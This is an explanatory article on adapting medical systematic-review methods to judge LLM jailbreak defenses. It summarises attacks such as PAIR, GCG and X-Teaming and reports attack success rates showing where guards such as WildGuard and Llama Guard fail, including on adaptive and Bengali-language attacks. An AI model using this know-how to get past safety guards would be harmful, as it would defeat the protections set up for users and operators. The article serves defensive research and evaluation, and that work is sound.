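# Systematic Review Methods for Judging Language Model Jailbreak Defenses

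## Jailbreaks, defenses and systematic reviews

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to comply with a request that its safety measures should block. A defense is any measure meant to reduce jailbreaks. Researchers have published many of both, usually reporting results as percentages, and anyone who runs a chatbot has to decide which results to believe. Medicine had the same problem with clinical trials and responded with the systematic review, which finds, selects, appraises and combines studies using methods fixed and published in advance. Whether systematic reviews can also show which jailbreak defenses work depends a good deal on what jailbreak experiments measure.

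### What a jailbreak is

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and has trained it never to name the murderer. A reader asks who did it, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The reader then asks for a book-club quiz with an answer key, and the chatbot names the murderer in the key. The reader wanted the same information both times and changed only the wording of the request. Researchers worry about cases where the blocked content is something harmful, such as hate speech or help with a crime.

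Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, put this into symbols. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's form of review, which organizes earlier work and often reruns experiments.) The attacker starts with a harmful request P_harm that the model would refuse and applies a transformation T to get the jailbreak prompt P_j = T(P_harm). The model gives a response R, and a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, compares R with the original request and returns "true" if the response fulfills it. The judge does not see the reworded prompt, because the rewording may have hidden the request too well for a sensible comparison. In the publisher's case, the judge checks only whether the response names the murderer, not whether it is a good quiz.

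Jailbreaking is sometimes confused with prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack, in which the user types the attack. In *indirect* prompt injection, somebody else plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) covers both direct and indirect attacks, and notes that one page of NIST's report also lists jailbreaking under the indirect kind.

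### Where defenses act

In the oldest type of defense, developers train the model further on curated examples so that it refuses harmful requests by itself. This adds almost no computation to each answer, but it requires access to the model's internals, and developers have to repeat the work for every new model. Seven of the 20 defenses that Xu and colleagues tabulate are of this type.

Other defenses act on the input. A guard classifier, such as Llama Guard, is a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs. It can block a suspicious prompt before it reaches the chatbot. A cruder filter measures perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is as ordinary language. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate review of external guardrails only, note that perplexity filters catch only attacks that add unreadable strings to the prompt. Developers can also leave the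 user's prompt unchanged and add safety reminders to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation.

During generation, a defense can bias the choice of each next word toward safe continuations or stop the model partway through an answer. After generation, a filter or a second model checks the response and can block or rewrite it.

Reviewers can disagree about which of these families a defense belongs to. Xu and colleagues classify a defense called Hidden State Guard as an input filter, but it works by reading the chatbot's internal representations of the prompt, so another reviewer could reasonably put it under generation. NIST instead sorts defenses by the phase of a model's life in which they are applied. These choices matter because a review has to group studies before it can combine them, and different groupings can give different answers.

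### What a defense paper reports

A typical paper that proposes a defense picks a model, a set of harmful requests, a few known attacks and a judge. Its authors run the attacks on the bare model, switch the defense on and run them again. The number they report is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

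Here N is the number of attempts, and S_k is 1 if attempt k succeeded and 0 if it failed. Papers differ in details such as what they count as an attempt, but all use the same basic formula. Many authors report a defense's effect as the relative reduction, which is the drop in ASR divided by the ASR without the defense. If 80 of 100 attempts succeed without the defense and 20 of 100 succeed with it, the relative reduction is 75%.

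Xu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 13 attacks and 5 defenses on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, mainly using requests from HarmBench, a public test set from early 2024. The table below covers one attack, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request based on the target's replies. The two defenses shown are SelfReminder, which adds safety reminders to the system prompt, and the guard classifier Llama Guard. The last column is calculated from the other two.

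| Defense | Model | ASR without defense | Relative reduction | ASR with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Mistral-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama Guard | Mistral-7B | 79.5% | 24.5% | 60.0% |
| SelfReminder | Llama-3-8B | 37.0% | 78.4% | 8.0% |
| Llama Guard | Llama-3-8B | 37.0% | 0% | 37.0% |

On Mistral, Llama Guard does somewhat better than the reminder. On Llama, the reminder removes more than three quarters of the successful attacks and Llama Guard removes none. But against LLM-Adaptive, another of the 13 attacks, Llama Guard's relative reduction on Llama was 100%. A paper that tested Llama Guard on only one attack could therefore have accurately reported a reduction anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack. These results all come from one team using one setup. Between papers, the requests and the judge usually differ too.

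ASR also doesn't measure how much a defense reduces a chatbot's usefulness. A chatbot that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, but it is useless. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure the share of harmless requests that a guardrail wrongly blocks, which is one form of over-refusal. But Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone.

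### How medicine came to distrust the expert review

One way to make sense of such results is to have an expert read them and write a survey, known as a narrative review. Medicine relied on narrative reviews for most of the twentieth century. The expert chose which studies to discuss, weighed them by judgment and drew a conclusion. *A Brief History of Research Synthesis* (Chalmers, Hedges and Cooper, 2002) quotes the social scientist David Pillemer, who complained in 1984 that different reviewers often reached very different conclusions from the same studies. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow examined review articles in four major medical journals and concluded that they had not used scientific methods to identify, assess or combine the evidence.

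That complaint was about method, and experienced doctors might have gotten the answers right anyway. Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) tested this for heart attack treatments in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*. They collected the randomized trials of each treatment and recalculated the combined result with each new trial to find when the evidence became convincing. Then they compared those dates with the advice in textbooks and review articles.

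In the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, Drummond Rennie, the journal editor who handled the paper, and Iain Chalmers, a founder of modern research synthesis, report that expert advice lagged behind the trial evidence. Thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve blood clots, could have been shown to work 13 years before more than half of the experts recommended them even for specific uses. Seven years after the pooled trials had established a reduction in deaths of about 20%, 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental. Some experts also kept recommending drugs that did not improve survival or may have harmed it.

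The comparison covers only one disease, but it is hard to dismiss, and it helped to launch the organization now called Cochrane. The organization is named after Archie Cochrane, a British doctor who in 1979 criticized his profession for not organizing regular critical summaries of all relevant randomized trials. According to *Chapter I* of its handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), 77 people from nine countries attended the first meeting in Oxford, and the organization dates its founding to 1993.

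A meta-analysis is the statistical step that merges several studies' results into one estimate. A systematic review may omit this step, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Chalmers and colleagues recount that Karl Pearson averaged the results of studies of a typhoid vaccine in 1904, but methods for reducing bias in reviews got proper attention only in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Those methods matter because averaging makes an estimate more precise without making it less biased. If reviewers pool 50 favorable studies of a jailbreak defense and miss the ten unfavorable ones, they get a very precise estimate that overstates how well the defense works.

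Jailbreak research is now roughly where medicine was when Mulrow wrote. Barcha Correia and colleagues found seven earlier peer-reviewed surveys of defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking, and none was systematic. Their January 2026 review of 88 studies is, by their account, the first systematic one.

### PRISMA, the Cochrane Handbook and GRADE

Three names recur in almost every medical review, and they do different jobs.

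The *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions* explains the methods for systematic reviews and the reasons for them. Its rules are mostly meant to limit the reviewers' own biases. In *Chapter 1*, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) ask the team to write a protocol first, so that choices about which studies count do not depend on what those studies found. Cochrane does not publish reviews by a single author, since at least two people should select the studies and extract the data independently. It also bars companies with an interest in the outcome from funding a review. That rule would matter for jailbreak defenses, because the inventors of a defense often run its main evaluation.

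PRISMA 2020 is a reporting standard, a checklist of 27 items that a published review should describe. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) write in *The PRISMA 2020 statement* that it is not a guide to conducting reviews and that nobody should use it to assess their quality. For example, one item asks authors to state either where readers can find the protocol or that they did not prepare one, so a review with no protocol can satisfy it. Authors who say they followed PRISMA are saying that they described their methods, and readers still have to judge whether those methods were good.

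Near the end of a systematic review, reviewers use GRADE to rate how confident readers can be in the combined evidence on a given outcome. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists its four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Clinical guideline developers also use GRADE to move from evidence to recommendations, as Guyatt (2025) explains in *Core GRADE 1*.

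The order of work is fairly settled. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, gives ten steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Plan the eligibility criteria, which decide what kinds of study count.
3. Plan the methods.
4. Search for studies.
5. Apply the eligibility criteria.
6. Collect data.
7. Assess the studies for risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or reporting pushed its result away from the truth.
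8. Analyze and present the results.
9. Interpret the results and draw conclusions.
10. Improve and update the review.

The first three steps go into the protocol. Some tasks that take a lot of work in reviews of jailbreak studies are not listed as separate steps. Reviewers have to remove duplicate records after the search, and they have to ask which results were never published before trusting a combined figure.

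### Where jailbreak research differs from medicine

The heart-attack trials suited this procedure unusually well. Their outcome was death, which needs little interpretation, and the disease did not change in response to what textbooks recommended. Trials were also hard to repeat, so it was worth learning as much as possible from the old results.

Jailbreak experiments are quick to run by comparison. When Xu and colleagues timed their 13 attacks on Llama-3-8B, the average times ranged from about 10 seconds to about 11 minutes. A reviewer who distrusts a published result can often rerun the experiment if the code is public and the model is still available. That may be a better use of time than spending weeks appraising the original paper, so the security field's habit of rerunning experiments in its reviews seems sensible.

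The models also change faster than reviewers work. Cumpston and colleagues acknowledge that a full Cochrane review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol. The SoK by Xu and colleagues came out in 2026, and the newest models in it date from 2025; their developers have since moved on to others. Older results may therefore be out of date, but a reviewer cannot simply discount a study by its age. Xu and colleagues describe a leap in robustness among recent models, but their own table shows it in only some of them. The LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, and never on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025. But it also succeeded 95% of the time on Qwen3-235B, another 2025 model, whose average attack success rate over all 13 attacks (about 62%) was slightly above that of GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 59%).

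Attackers adapt to jailbreak defenses, much as bacteria adapt to antibiotics. But bacteria adapt by selection over generations, while an attacker can read the paper describing a defense on the day it appears. Attackers can also read the code for 16 of the 20 defenses in Xu and colleagues' table, because it is public. Security researchers therefore distinguish a static test, which reuses a fixed set of known jailbreak prompts, from an adaptive test, in which the testers know the defense and adjust their attempts to it.

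The difference reaches down to the quantity that a review ought to estimate. A drug trial estimates an average over patients, and for many decisions an average is what a doctor needs. Wang and colleagues define the attacker's aim as a maximum:

$$\sup_{P}\ \Pr\big[\text{JUDGE}(R,G)=\text{True}\big]$$

This is the highest probability, over all prompts P, of a response R that meets the harmful objective G. ASR is an average over the prompts the researchers tried. If the judge is accurate, and leaving chance aside, that average cannot exceed the maximum for the same requests. A defense can therefore have a low ASR on a static test and still fail against the first person who studies it.

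## Writing the review question and protocol

Whether guard classifiers work depends on the model, the attacker and the measure of success. Medical reviewers settle such details before they collect any studies and record them in a protocol, a dated document that fixes the review's question, search, criteria and analysis. The question comes first because the search, criteria and analysis depend on it.

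### Adapting the clinical question

Medical reviewers usually build a question from a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome (PICO). *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether aspirin lowers the risk of stroke in elderly people who have already had one. A question about jailbreak defenses can take the same form, with one addition.

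| Element | Aspirin review | Review of a jailbreak defense |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Elderly people who have had a stroke | A chat model, its exact version and its deployment |
| Intervention | Aspirin | The defense, such as a guard classifier |
| Comparator | No aspirin | The same model without the defense, or with a rival one |
| Outcome | Another stroke | Harmful compliance |
| Threat model | None | What the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend |

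A model's name does not fully specify a review's population, because developers release new versions under old names and operators add their own system prompts and filters. Of the 28 earlier works that Xu and colleagues compared, only 13 covered differences between model versions.

Reviewers also need to define the comparator carefully. Kitchenham (2007), in *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*, adapts medical review methods for software researchers and warns that "not using the intervention" is an inadequate description of a control group. Programmers who try a new technique usually get training in it, which might explain their better results. Adding a filter doesn't train the language model behind it, so the unguarded model is a cleaner control than software researchers usually get. But "unguarded" can still be vague, because most chat models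 have safety training. When Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the web on Llama-3-8B with no guardrail, only 7.8% succeeded. Reviewers therefore have to list the safety measures present in both conditions.

Kitchenham also warns about surrogate measures, such as using the number of defects found in testing to measure software quality. For guard classifiers, an obvious surrogate is the share of jailbreak prompts that get past the guard. In the same experiment, Llama Guard let through 56.3% of the prompts when it screened inputs, but the guarded system complied harmfully with only 6.2%, because the model refused most of what got through. The 56.3% describes the guard alone, while users encounter the whole system. Even so, the guard reduced harmful compliance only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.2%.

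Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, arrived at a similar scheme without starting from PICO. They describe every result by its model, attack, defense, sample of prompts and judge. Reviewers could borrow the last two, since an outcome such as "harmful compliance" is hard to interpret until they name the prompts and the judge. An attack is narrower than a threat model, though, because it identifies a technique but not who would use it or how long they would keep trying.

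### Why the threat model changes the question

WildGuard is a guard classifier that can screen prompts or responses. Wang and colleagues tested its input version on Llama-3-8B against nine attacks, including these two:

| Attack | ASR without WildGuard | ASR with WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected from the web | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| X-Teaming, in which AI agents plan a conversation and revise it as they go | 91% | 96% |

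WildGuard removed about 95% of the successes from the collected prompts but did nothing useful against X-Teaming, where the apparent rise in successes comes from only 100 requests and could easily be chance. A reviewer who averaged the two attacks would get a success rate of 49.4% without the guard and 48.2% with it, and would conclude that WildGuard hardly matters. That conclusion is badly wrong for an operator whose users paste in prompts they found online. The average also misleads an operator who expects determined attackers, because it shows a small benefit that WildGuard did not provide against X-Teaming.

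Both results are valid, but the first applies to people who copy existing attacks and the second to attackers who hold a conversation and react to the replies. Even X-Teaming falls short of a fully adaptive test, because Wang and colleagues do not describe tailoring it to WildGuard.

The attacker's access and effort matter too. For an attack called GCG, Wang and colleagues optimized strings of text over 500 rounds using the target model's internals, which an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot cannot see. For LLM-Fuzzer, another attack, they allowed up to 200 queries to the target. Xu and colleagues consider attackers with and without access to the model's internals, but exclude those who can retrain the model or write the opening of its answer. A study that allowed retraining would measure something else, even if it reported the result as an ASR.

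One review can cover several threat models. Thomas and colleagues use PICO at three levels: the whole review, each synthesis within it, and what each included study investigated. A broad review can thus contain narrow comparisons. They quote the statistician Gene Glass, who defended mixing apples and oranges on the ground that comparing apples with apples is trivial. His argument is a good reason to put static and adaptive tests in one review, where readers can see the contrast, but it doesn't justify averaging their results.

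A narrow review is easier to manage, but Thomas and colleagues point out that reviewers could choose the scope to get the result they want. A vendor of guard classifiers, for example, could easily limit its review to static tests, follow every other rule and publish a flattering answer.

### An example protocol

Suppose a team wants to know whether guard classifiers on inputs and outputs reduce harmful compliance in chat models, compared with the same models unguarded. The core of its protocol might look like this:

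| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models | Text chat models with safety training; the study must name the exact version |
| Defense | A separate model that reads prompts, responses or both and can block them |
| Comparator | The same model, system prompt and settings without the guard, tested by the same researchers on the same requests |
| Threat model | Attackers who can send text and read replies, but cannot see the target's internals or retrain it; the study must state how many attempts they get |
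| Publications | Any language, published or unpublished |
| Primary outcome | Share of harmful requests for which the whole system gives at least one harmful answer within the allowed attempts |
| Further outcomes | Over-refusal; added delay; added computing cost |
| Separate syntheses | Static tests and adaptive tests |
| Planned subgroups | Guard on input, output or both; single prompts or conversations; English or other languages |

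Some of these rules exclude a lot. The threat model excludes GCG results when the researchers tuned the text on the target itself, but keeps them when they tuned it on a different model and then tried it on the target. The definition of the defense excludes GradientCuff, which detects jailbreaks from the target model's own refusal behavior. This exclusion matters because GradientCuff cut X-Teaming's success rate from 91% to 64%, the largest drop against that attack among Wang and colleagues' guardrails. A decent argument exists for including GradientCuff, but a team that decided after seeing the 64% could hardly avoid thinking about how the decision would affect its conclusion.

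The primary outcome counts requests, but many papers count attempts, so some otherwise eligible studies won't report it. Cochrane's *Planning the review methods at protocol stage* tells reviewers not to base their choice of outcomes on what the available studies are likely to have measured. The team should keep the primary outcome and report how many studies measured it.

The protocol should include over-refusal because Cochrane requires reviewers to consider adverse effects. The team should measure it separately on everyday requests and on harmless requests that look suspicious, since guards tend to make more mistakes on the second kind. Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of a set of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts when it screened inputs, and fewer than 5% when it screened outputs. Averaged over the nine attacks, the input version let through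 14.3% of harmful answers and the output version 15.8%. An operator with many legitimate users might well prefer the output version, but a review that measured only attack success rate would rank it second.

Delay and memory use can also affect the choice of guardrail. The input version of GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons step by step before it decides, had the lowest average ASR of any guardrail in the comparison, 13.5%, but it was also among the slowest and used the most memory. The delay a guard adds can be negative, because the chatbot doesn't have to answer prompts that the guard blocks.

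The protocol should specify only a few subgroups and give a reason for each. Cochrane warns that reviewers who try enough subgroups will, by chance, find one that seems to explain the differences between studies. The results for WildGuard justify separating input guards from output guards, and X-Teaming justifies separating conversations from single prompts. Language is also a justified subgroup because WildGuard let through 79.7% of a set of jailbreak prompts in Bengali, against 3.3% of the prompts from the web. All of these reasons come from published results, so the team should state in its protocol that it had already read them. Lasserson and colleagues accept that reviewers will often know some of the evidence beforehand, and this is one reason they want methodologists from outside the field on the team.

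### What preregistration prevents

Preregistration means putting the protocol in a dated public record before the review begins. Cochrane publishes its protocols, and reviewers can also use PROSPERO, an international register of systematic reviews on health topics. A team reviewing jailbreak defenses would need to register its protocol elsewhere, such as on the Open Science Framework, a general research archive.

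In *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010) compared 288 Cochrane reviews with their protocols and found that 64 had changed at least one outcome. In 48 of those, the change affected a primary outcome. They asked the lead authors why, and 28 could remember a reason. Eight of the 28 had made the change after reading the trial results. Only four of the 64 reviews explained the change in print, and none of the eight did.

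The changes also tended to favor statistically significant results. When reviewers had added a primary outcome or promoted one from a lower rank, 14 of 26 meta-analyses were significant, compared with 67 of 206 where nothing had changed (relative risk 1.66, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). With only 26 analyses in the first group, this is modest evidence, and some of the promotions were surely sensible. The study also found no sign that reviewers had demoted outcomes for being insignificant. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, a 2026 study of reviews of light therapy, found a milder problem. Of 129 registered reviews, 29 departed from the protocol, but only five had altered outcomes.

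Preregistration lets other people find out when reviewers change their minds, though it doesn't prevent the changes. Kirkham and colleagues could not have done their study without the protocols. A reviewer of jailbreak defenses has at least as many chances to change the methods. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only a 5 as a success. A reviewer with access to the scores could count the 4s as well if that made the preferred defense look better. Choosing which attacks to include offers even more room for adjustment. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut LLM-Fuzzer's success rate from 49% to zero, but TAP, another automated attack, succeeded 17% of the time with Prompt Guard and 13% without it.

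The protocol will need some changes because the field moves so fast. Lasserson and colleagues allow changes as long as reviewers declare them and do not base them on how they affect the result. Reviewers could, for example, add a model released after the protocol was written, but they could not drop an attack because the guard failed against it.

### SoKs, software engineering and Cochrane

Kitchenham asks reviewers to write down nearly everything that Cochrane asks for: the questions, the search, the selection criteria, the quality checklists, the data to extract and the method of synthesis. She also adopts Mark Petticrew and Helen Roberts's addition of C, for context, to PICO, and uses it mainly to separate experiments on students doing small tasks from experiments on professionals. In a jailbreak review, context can partly cover deployment, but it doesn't cover the attacker.

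The differences are mostly in enforcement. Cochrane makes its planning standards mandatory and publishes the protocol. Kitchenham wants independent experts to check the protocol if the team can pay for them, and tells doctoral students to show it to their supervisors, but her instructions for protocols do not require publication. She also expects teams to revise their questions while drafting and tells them to pilot the plan on a few studies first. A pilot would be useful in jailbreak research because it would quickly show how many papers don't state the number of attempts. A later *Template for a Systematic Review Protocol* by Kitchenham, Budgen and Brereton (2016) opens with a record of changes and, where appropriate, the reasons for them.

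Her advice to leave the population unrestricted fits jailbreak research less well. She suggests it because software engineering has so few experiments, but jailbreak researchers have produced plenty, so a review team can require exact model versions and a stated threat model.

SoK authors tend to fix the settings of their experiments rather than the procedure for their literature review. Hong and colleagues gathered 272 papers with the help of earlier surveys and curated lists, sorted them with some help from GPT-4.1, and refined their categories over several rounds. They give criteria for keeping a paper, but they don't mention a protocol written beforehand when they describe the literature review. They use the word "protocol" for the settings of their own experiments, which they controlled strictly. They ran 20 attacks and nine defenses on 11 models with the same 100 harmful requests, and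 they kept the outputs so that others could check the comparisons. Medical reviewers can't standardize their evidence in this way, because they can't make old trials use the same patients.

An SoK can give a fairer comparison of the defenses its authors chose to run, while a Cochrane-style protocol gives better protection against a biased choice of studies. A jailbreak review could do both by registering its selection rules and experimental settings together. Cochrane's standard is also not typical of medical reviews. Kirkham and colleagues cite a finding that only 11% of non-Cochrane treatment reviews published in 2004 mentioned a protocol.

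### Evidence gap maps and the choice of outcomes

A full review takes a long time, so a team may first want to know which questions have been studied. An evidence gap map is a grid with interventions down the side and outcomes across the top. Each cell shows how much evidence exists on that pairing and often how good it is, so gaps are easy to see. UNICEF and the World Health Organization produce such maps, and some people in AI safety have proposed them as a guide to funding and research priorities. The main objection is that the field has not agreed on the outcomes that would form the columns.

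For AI safety as a whole, the objection seems right. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 proposed measures from 13 documents and sorted 815 of them into 23 subcategories. Many came with no indication of which risk they were meant to reduce, so the catalog is useful but could supply only the rows of a gap map, not its columns.

Jailbreak defenses are a much narrower subject, and researchers nearly agree on the criteria for comparing them. Wang and colleagues score guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. Xu and colleagues score defenses on nearly the same three criteria: the reduction in attack success rate, the added overhead, and how well the model still performs ordinary tasks.

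Most earlier work covers only part of that list. Xu and colleagues report that 20 of 28 works judge attacks by ASR alone, which looks slightly high because the rows in their table add up to 18. On defenses, the table shows that 14 works cover the reduction in ASR, five cover the effect on ordinary use and five cover cost. Only three cover all three. These works are benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, so the counts cannot fill in a gap map of individual experiments, but they do suggest where its empty cells would be. A team could start checking those cells with the 88 studies that Barcha Correia and colleagues reviewed.

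Papers can use the same heading for different measurements. For utility, Wang and colleagues count harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly flags, while Xu and colleagues measure the change in a model's performance on standard tasks. A guard that blocks innocent questions about medication could do badly on the first measure and lose nothing on the second if the standard tasks were all arithmetic. A gap map can put both results in one column because it only has to show which outcomes have been studied, but a meta-analysis cannot combine them without a common measure.

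## Searching databases, preprints and curated lists

The example protocol for guard classifiers accepts studies in any language, published or unpublished. The team has to find these studies, and a search that misses many can make the review unreliable even if the protocol is good.

### How a clinical search works

Medical reviewers search several databases because no single one covers every journal. A Cochrane team looking for trials would normally search at least MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL, which is Cochrane's own register of trials. For each database, the team writes a search string that combines keywords with AND and OR. A simple string for the question about aspirin and stroke might be:

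```
(aspirin OR "acetylsalicylic acid")
AND (stroke* OR "cerebrovascular accident*")
AND (random* OR placebo*)
```

Each OR adds a synonym and widens the search, while each AND narrows it. The asterisk stands for any ending, so "random*" matches both "randomized" and "randomly". Under the PRISMA reporting checklist, authors should publish the full search string for every database so that others can rerun the search.

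A search has high sensitivity if it finds most of the relevant studies that exist, and high precision if most of the records it returns are relevant. Raising one usually lowers the other. Medical reviewers favor sensitivity because they can dismiss an irrelevant title in seconds but can't appraise a study the search missed. A team may well screen thousands of records to find a few dozen trials.

Databases mostly hold published work, so reviewers search other sources too. Trial registries list many trials that began but were never published in a journal, and researchers or drug companies sometimes share unpublished results on request. Reviewers also read the reference lists of the studies they have found and look up later papers that cite those studies. This can catch relevant studies that use unusual terms.

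The published review includes a flow diagram that shows how many records came from each source, how many duplicates the team removed, and how many studies it rejected and why. Readers can use the diagram to judge how well each part of the search worked.

### What one search of Scopus found

The systematic review by Barcha Correia and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of São Paulo, gives enough detail for this kind of check. Their main source was Scopus, an index of peer-reviewed work from publishers such as Elsevier, IEEE, Springer and ACM. They tried out keywords on Google Scholar, then searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus with this string:

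```
("LLM" OR "large language model" OR "GenAI" OR "generative AI"
 OR "generative artificial intelligence" OR "transformer")
AND ("prompt injection" OR "jailbreak*")
```

They added the academic references from the defense chapters of NIST's report on attacks against machine learning. To be kept, a paper had to propose, build and test a defense for a text-to-text model. It also had to be in English and free to read.

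| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Returned by Scopus | 217 |
| Added from NIST's references | 33 |
| Pool | 250 |
| Rejected: no defense proposed, built and tested | 154 |
| Rejected: not a text-to-text model | 18 |
| Rejected: behind a paywall or not in English | 7 |
| Kept | 71 |
| Added by hand | 17 |
| Final set | 88 |

The review's flow diagram appears to trace 52 of the final 88 studies to Scopus, 19 to NIST and 17 to other sources. A remark elsewhere in the review that nearly 70 of the 88 studies are missing from NIST's report supports this reading, since 88 minus 19 is 69. The Scopus search therefore found about 59% of the included studies.

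Even 59% probably overstates the search's sensitivity, because the 88 include only studies that the team found. The team added the last 17 because those papers drew on important strategies that the others did not cover. Under that rule, a paper about another guard classifier was unlikely to be added by hand. That rule was reasonable for one of the review's main questions, whether NIST's categories cover the defenses that exist, since one example is enough to show that a category is missing. But a team that wants to know how well guard classifiers work needs to find as many studies of them as it can.

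Some of the 17 were not the kind of paper that Scopus covers. The reference list gives 11 of them as preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review. These include Anthropic's paper on Constitutional Classifiers, a prominent guard system that a review of guards would need to cover.

The other six had appeared in a journal or at a conference. Timing may explain why the search missed some of them, since two come from a conference held in November 2025. In at least one case, though, the search string may be the reason. "Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders", published in a *Nature* journal in 2023, introduced SelfReminder, a defense that adds safety reminders to the system prompt. The title mentions ChatGPT but uses none of the string's terms for language models. If the abstract and keywords also lacked them, the search would have missed this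 well-known defense.

The Llama Guard paper has the opposite problem, because its title describes an "LLM-based input-output safeguard" but mentions neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection. A team reviewing guard classifiers should therefore add "ChatGPT" and "chatbot*" to the first half of the string, and "safeguard*", "guardrail*" and "content moderation" to the second. Medical librarians often test a draft string by checking whether it finds papers they already know are relevant. The SelfReminder and Llama Guard papers would be good to include in such a test.

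A broader search string would return more irrelevant papers, but Barcha Correia and colleagues could have screened more of them. They kept 52 of the 217 Scopus records, or 24%, which is very high precision by medical standards, and a team that can screen 250 records can probably screen 2,000.

### Paywalls, preprints and hand-picked papers

Six of the seven papers rejected for access or language were apparently behind a paywall. Excluding them probably had little effect here, since the final set would have grown only from 88 to 94 even if all six had met the other criteria. It is still a bad rule, because free access doesn't show whether a paper's defense works, and reviewers can usually get a copy from a university library or by emailing the authors. The omissions may also not be random, because the leading machine learning conferences publish their papers for free while many smaller venues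 do not.

The review's treatment of preprints is a bigger concern. Its authors did not search for preprints systematically, but could include one if NIST had cited it or if they knew of it and thought it filled a gap. NIST chose prominent examples to illustrate its categories and did not try to survey the literature. As a result, famous preprints were much more likely to be included than obscure ones. Readers cannot tell from the review how this affected the results. A preprint may be famous because its defense looked unusually good, or because it came from a large company.

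Some of the 17 papers added by hand also stretched the review's own rules. The cutoff was August 2025, but two of the added preprints date from September and October. Three of the 17 introduced attacks (GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN) and were included as tools for evaluating defenses. Another two are about watermarking, which marks text so that people can later tell that a model wrote it, but doesn't stop a jailbreak. For the guard-classifier protocol, the relevant category is input and output filters, which holds 22 of the review's 88 studies. Some of those are blocklists or perplexity filters, so fewer than 22 are eligible.

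Other reviews searched more widely but described their methods in less detail. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), since extended to cover work through 2026, drew on IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and Google Scholar. Adding arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, was a clear improvement over searching Scopus alone. But the review lists search terms without explaining how they were combined, and its description of the search doesn't give the number of papers found or rejected. It also favored peer-reviewed papers and selected studies partly by citation impact. Papers need time to collect citations, so this approach could easily exclude a new study showing that a popular defense fails.

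Hong and colleagues describe their search in even less detail, naming no databases and giving no search string. They last updated their collection of 272 papers in May 2026 and kept papers whether or not the code was public. Barcha Correia and colleagues attract the most criticism here, which is a little unfair because theirs is the only one of the three searches that readers can check.

A jailbreak review needs to treat arXiv as a main source and search it directly, whereas medical reviewers can often treat preprints as a supplement to journals. The team can appraise preprints for bias in the same way as published papers, so it doesn't need to require peer review for inclusion. It has to watch for multiple versions of the same paper.

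### arXiv's rule on review articles

arXiv is a less complete source for reviews than for experiments. In October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them and peer review was complete. 404 Media reported that authors must send proof of the peer review, and quoted arXiv's complaint that generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

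arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of its existing rules more than a change of policy. Its general page, *Policies for specific content types*, supports that description: the list of content that arXiv typically accepts includes research articles, theses, lecture notes and translations, but not review articles.

Papers that propose or test a defense can still go straight onto arXiv, so the rule should not make individual experiments harder to find. However, a team that completes a systematic review will probably have to wait for a journal or conference to accept it before posting it there. This delay matters because the models under review may be out of date within months. The rule might not apply to an SoK with new experiments, since arXiv mainly objects to papers that report nothing new.

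The rule doesn't seem to have kept every recent review off arXiv. The arXiv version of the review by Barcha Correia and colleagues is dated January 27, 2026, and carries the line "Preprint submitted to Computer Science Review". The publisher's template prints that line automatically, so it doesn't show whether the journal had already accepted the paper.

Reviewers also need to find earlier reviews, because their reference lists are useful for citation chasing. Some may now be in university archives. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford's computer scientists to post their reviews there, so a search for reviews written since late 2025 should cover these archives as well as journals and conference proceedings.

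### Curated lists

Many researchers keep up with jailbreak papers through curated lists, which are pages of links maintained by hand, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub. The lists include preprints and take only minutes to read. GitHub stores every past version of a page, so a review team can state exactly which version it used.

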